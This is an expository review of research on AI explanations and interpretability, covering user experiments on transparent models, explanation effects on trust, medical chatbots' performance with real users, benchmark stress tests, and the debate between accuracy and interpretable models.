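Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a formula with either two or eight features. The two-feature version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded prediction, so the groups differed almost only in how the formula was presented.

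In the first two experiments, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature version with its workings hidden. On ordinary apartments, people with any version of the model did better than people without one, but they would have done even better if they had just accepted its predictions.

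Seeing the formula also made one kind of error harder to catch. The formula overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it gave full value to every bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. There was no such difference in the third experiment, where people estimated all the prices before encountering the model. The difference returned in the fourth, except among people who were warned that the apartment was unusual.

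Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself, and the effect of the warning fits this explanation. Participants could have worked out that two extra bathrooms added $700,000, but many seem not to have. The researchers had worked it out because they used the formula to design apartments it would misprice. Transparency seems to help people looking for failures more than people working through a list of cases.

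The participants were lay people using one simple formula, and an experienced estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms with or without the formula. Still, a formula with two features is about as transparent as a model can be, so the result casts doubt on the idea that users will catch errors just because they can see how a model works.

### Explanations of single outputs

Many systems explain one output at a time instead of showing the whole model. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested such explanations on three tasks. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The researchers picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

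Everyone who received help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the AI or a short argument for its answer.

On the beer reviews, participants working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. Participants reached 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the system also highlighted the words behind its answer. Explanations made no significant difference on the other tasks either, even when one of the researchers wrote them.

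The averages hide two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Suppose an explanation adds 2 points to people's accuracy on the 84% of cases the AI gets right and subtracts 10 on the other 16%. The first effect raises overall accuracy by 1.7 points and the second lowers it by 1.6, so they nearly cancel out.

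The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation did 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to people, who then became more careful with the AI.

Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier studies that had found that explanations improve decisions. In these studies, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people it advised, and people with its help did worse than the AI alone. In one, people were right 51% of the time on their own, the AI 87%, and people with the AI 75%. Anything that persuades people to accept more of such an AI's advice will raise their accuracy, whether or not it helps them understand anything.

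The confidence score probably helped because it indicated when the AI was likely to fail. The AI got 24 of the 25 beer reviews it was most confident about right, but only 18 of the other 25. If people accepted its answers on the first 25 and were right on 82% of the rest by their own judgment, they would reach 89% overall, which is what participants achieved. This doesn't prove that participants did this, and low-confidence reviews may also have been harder for people. Still, the result shows that a confidence score can help more than an explanation if the score is calibrated, as the researchers had made sure it was.

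### Accuracy can create a feeling of understanding

An explanation can also misrepresent the model. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, studied fidelity, or how truthfully an explanation gives the reasons for an output. They analysed data from 286 people who sorted 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive, then did so again with help from a classifier that had been right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time in an earlier test. The classifier highlighted the words that had decided its answer, random words, or nothing.

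| Classifier's accuracy | Trust with no explanation | With the true reasons | With random words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected people's trust in it, measured on a five-point scale, more than the explanations did. No explanation raised trust, perhaps because even the classifier's true reasons looked strange to people who expected it to reason like a human.

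People's behaviour was different. When the 97% classifier made a mistake, people abandoned a correct answer to follow it 36% of the time if they saw its true reasons and 6% if they saw no explanation. This is only weak evidence that honest explanations lead people to follow mistakes, because each person saw at most one such mistake and each group had only about 32 people. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous.

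The result for the classifier that was nearly always wrong is more reliable. The researchers trained it on reversed labels, so it always gave the opposite answer to the 97% classifier. Anyone who worked this out could have reversed its answers and been right 97% of the time. The two classifiers were equally predictable, but people rated the accurate one as more predictable. Even with no explanation, they rated their understanding of the accurate classifier at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.9 for the other. They seem to have taken agreement with their own answers as a sign that they understood how the classifier worked.

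### Medical chatbots and the people who use them

In the United States, 43 million patients ask chatbots medical questions at least once a month, according to *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025). The models behind these chatbots do very well on medical exams. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that performance carries over to the people who use them.

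In one study, 1,298 UK adults read descriptions of medical situations, such as a sudden and severe headache at the cinema. They named the conditions that might be responsible and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

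| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The models gave people no measurable advantage over the help they already had. The control group chose the right action about as often as people who used a model and was significantly better at naming a relevant condition.

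The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they received the full description. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message left out important details. People then failed to use many of the correct suggestions, which accounts for more than half of the total drop. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions people finally listed, 39% were correct, so they could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones.

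Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice a great deal. Two people sent it very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One got advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Two tests without human users would not have predicted these results. The models typically scored above the 60% pass mark on exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases they scored above 80% while users were less than 20% accurate. When the researchers had language models play the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but they did not do best on the same scenarios as people.

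The participants were not ill, and a real patient might describe their pain more fully, or panic and describe it worse. But the control group faced the same artificial task, so this can't easily explain why the models didn't help.

### What stress tests add

Exam scores can be misleading even about the model alone. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), a Microsoft Research paper, tested six leading models on six medical benchmarks. The models often chose the right answer even without the image that the question was about. They also switched answers after trivial changes to the prompt and gave convincing explanations based on flawed reasoning.

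When a model answers correctly without the image, the text may have made one answer likely, as it would for a well-prepared student. The model may still be able to read images, but its score is poor evidence that it can read a scan, which is the ability a hospital would be buying. Users who check an answer by asking the model for its reasons may also become more confident in a wrong one, because the explanations are convincing.

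Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and later models are more capable. *PSEBench* (2026) tests how well models assess reports of incidents that may have endangered patients. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 had almost the same accuracy, 97.0% and 97.8%. But GPT-5.5 was much better at flagging cases it might get wrong, scoring 66.5 on referring ambiguous cases for further review, compared with 7.8 for GPT-5.

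*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that emotional wording cut GPT-5's score on one measure from 6.53 to 3.98. In 5 of 40 cases, contradictory information made GPT-5 abandon a correct judgment that Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max kept. Even so, all four models remained good at recognising which problem was most urgent.

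Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged how urgently patients needed care. They were right 63.6% of the time in an exam-style format and 70.1% of the time when they could reply freely to messages written as a patient might write them.

In these three tests, researchers gave the cases directly to the models, so the results can't show whether the gap that Bean and colleagues found has closed. One likely cause remained in May 2026. According to *SymptomAI* (2026), all the major consumer chatbots let the user lead the conversation and don't insist on asking about symptoms before suggesting a diagnosis. Doctors do ask, and in a 1975 study cited in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the referral letter and the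 patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. A chatbot that asked the right questions first might recover much of what users leave out, but users would still have to choose between its suggestions.

### The case for accuracy over explanation

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because of a theory about how the disease returned, and it took clinical trials to show that the theory was wrong.

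Some authors conclude that doctors should judge an algorithm as they judge a drug, by whether careful tests show that it works. If 1,000 people in a screening programme have cancer, a system with 92% sensitivity finds 20 more of them than one with 90%. Choosing the less sensitive system because people can understand how it works would then lead to more deaths. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard discuss the charge that putting interpretability first may be a "lethal prejudice".

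For this argument to work, the tests must measure the effect of the decisions people make with the system. A drug trial does this by giving the drug to a random group of patients and recording what happens to them. A test on held-out records changes nobody's treatment, so it can't measure that effect. The pneumonia network did well on past records but could still have killed asthmatic patients. Epic's first sepsis model had a good reported score but did worse at Michigan, and the chatbots' score fell from 95% to less than 35% when people used them.

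A randomised trial of the pneumonia network could have revealed the danger, but some asthmatic patients might have died. A trial that reported only the overall death rate might have missed the harm, because asthmatic patients were a minority and the network might have helped everyone else. To detect it, someone would have had to know which group to examine separately, and a readable model can help people identify such groups.

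Hatherley and colleagues reply that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems. In an invented example, doctors are right 80% of the time alone and 92% with a black box, but they use it in only half of their cases, so they are right 86% of the time overall. An interpretable system that raises their accuracy to only 89% does more good if they use it in every case. This argument depends on doctors refusing to use black boxes, and they don't always refuse, since hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model.

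### The case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects the choice between accuracy and explanation. She argues that developers should build understandable models from the start, and that adding explanations to black boxes will perpetuate bad practice. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes her proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy.

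Rudin's rule depends on interpretable models being about as accurate as black boxes in most high-stakes uses. The pneumonia study supports her, since its interpretable model had the highest AUC for pneumonia and was only 0.0002 behind the best black box for hospital readmissions. But both tasks used tables of test results, diagnoses and similar facts. Although Rudin also gives an example from computer vision, no interpretable model comes close to a large language model in conversation. Her rule would therefore do little to improve medical chatbots, since it could only allow them in high-stakes use or keep them out.

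The model must also be small enough for people to examine. The hospital readmission model has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues illustrated it with three patients, showing the six terms that added most to each patient's predicted risk. A doctor can understand any one term, but few people would read all of them, so a dangerous pattern could go unnoticed.

Rudin's rule is also hard to apply in practice because nobody can prove that no good interpretable model exists, only that several serious attempts to build one failed. A regulator could instead require evidence of those attempts, which would be easier to enforce and would still prevent companies from choosing a black box out of habit.

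In experiments with users, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that a readable model didn't help lay people decide individual cases. These results don't refute Rudin, whose case is much stronger when the readers are experts who inspect the model before anyone uses it, as in the pneumonia project. For users who have to decide when to override a model, the evidence is better for showing a calibrated confidence score or a warning about an unusual case than for showing how the model works.

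### What the public prefers

In seven studies, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues asked 2,475 people how much they care about explanations of AI decisions (*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). Representative US and UK samples rated the importance of understanding an AI's decisions at about 3.7 out of 5. People cared more when the stakes were high or when the AI was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines in a shortage.

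When people had to trade off explanation against accuracy, they preferred accuracy on average, and this preference was slightly stronger when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. High stakes made people want both more, but the increase was larger for accuracy.

This result is weaker support for black boxes than it seems. People answered by moving a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but "not at all accurate". Since an AI that is never accurate is useless however clear its reasons are, a preference on this scale is little evidence of whether someone would give up one or two points of accuracy for a model they could understand, which is closer to the choice hospitals and banks face. The instructions also described accuracy in terms of avoiding mistakes, which may have made it more attractive.

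Using these attitudes to argue for black boxes also requires assuming that participants meant the kind of accuracy these systems offer. They were presumably thinking of an AI that makes the right decision about them, rather than one whose outputs match old records.

People's preferences also depend on what they could do with an explanation. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two UK citizens' juries, each with 18 members of the public who spent five days on the subject. The jurors favoured accuracy in two healthcare scenarios. A patient with a blocked artery, for example, mainly needs the diagnosis to be right. In two scenarios outside healthcare, the jurors valued explanations at least as much as accuracy, partly because explanations give people a chance to learn and improve their prospects. A rejected job applicant, for instance, can use the reason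 to prepare a better application.
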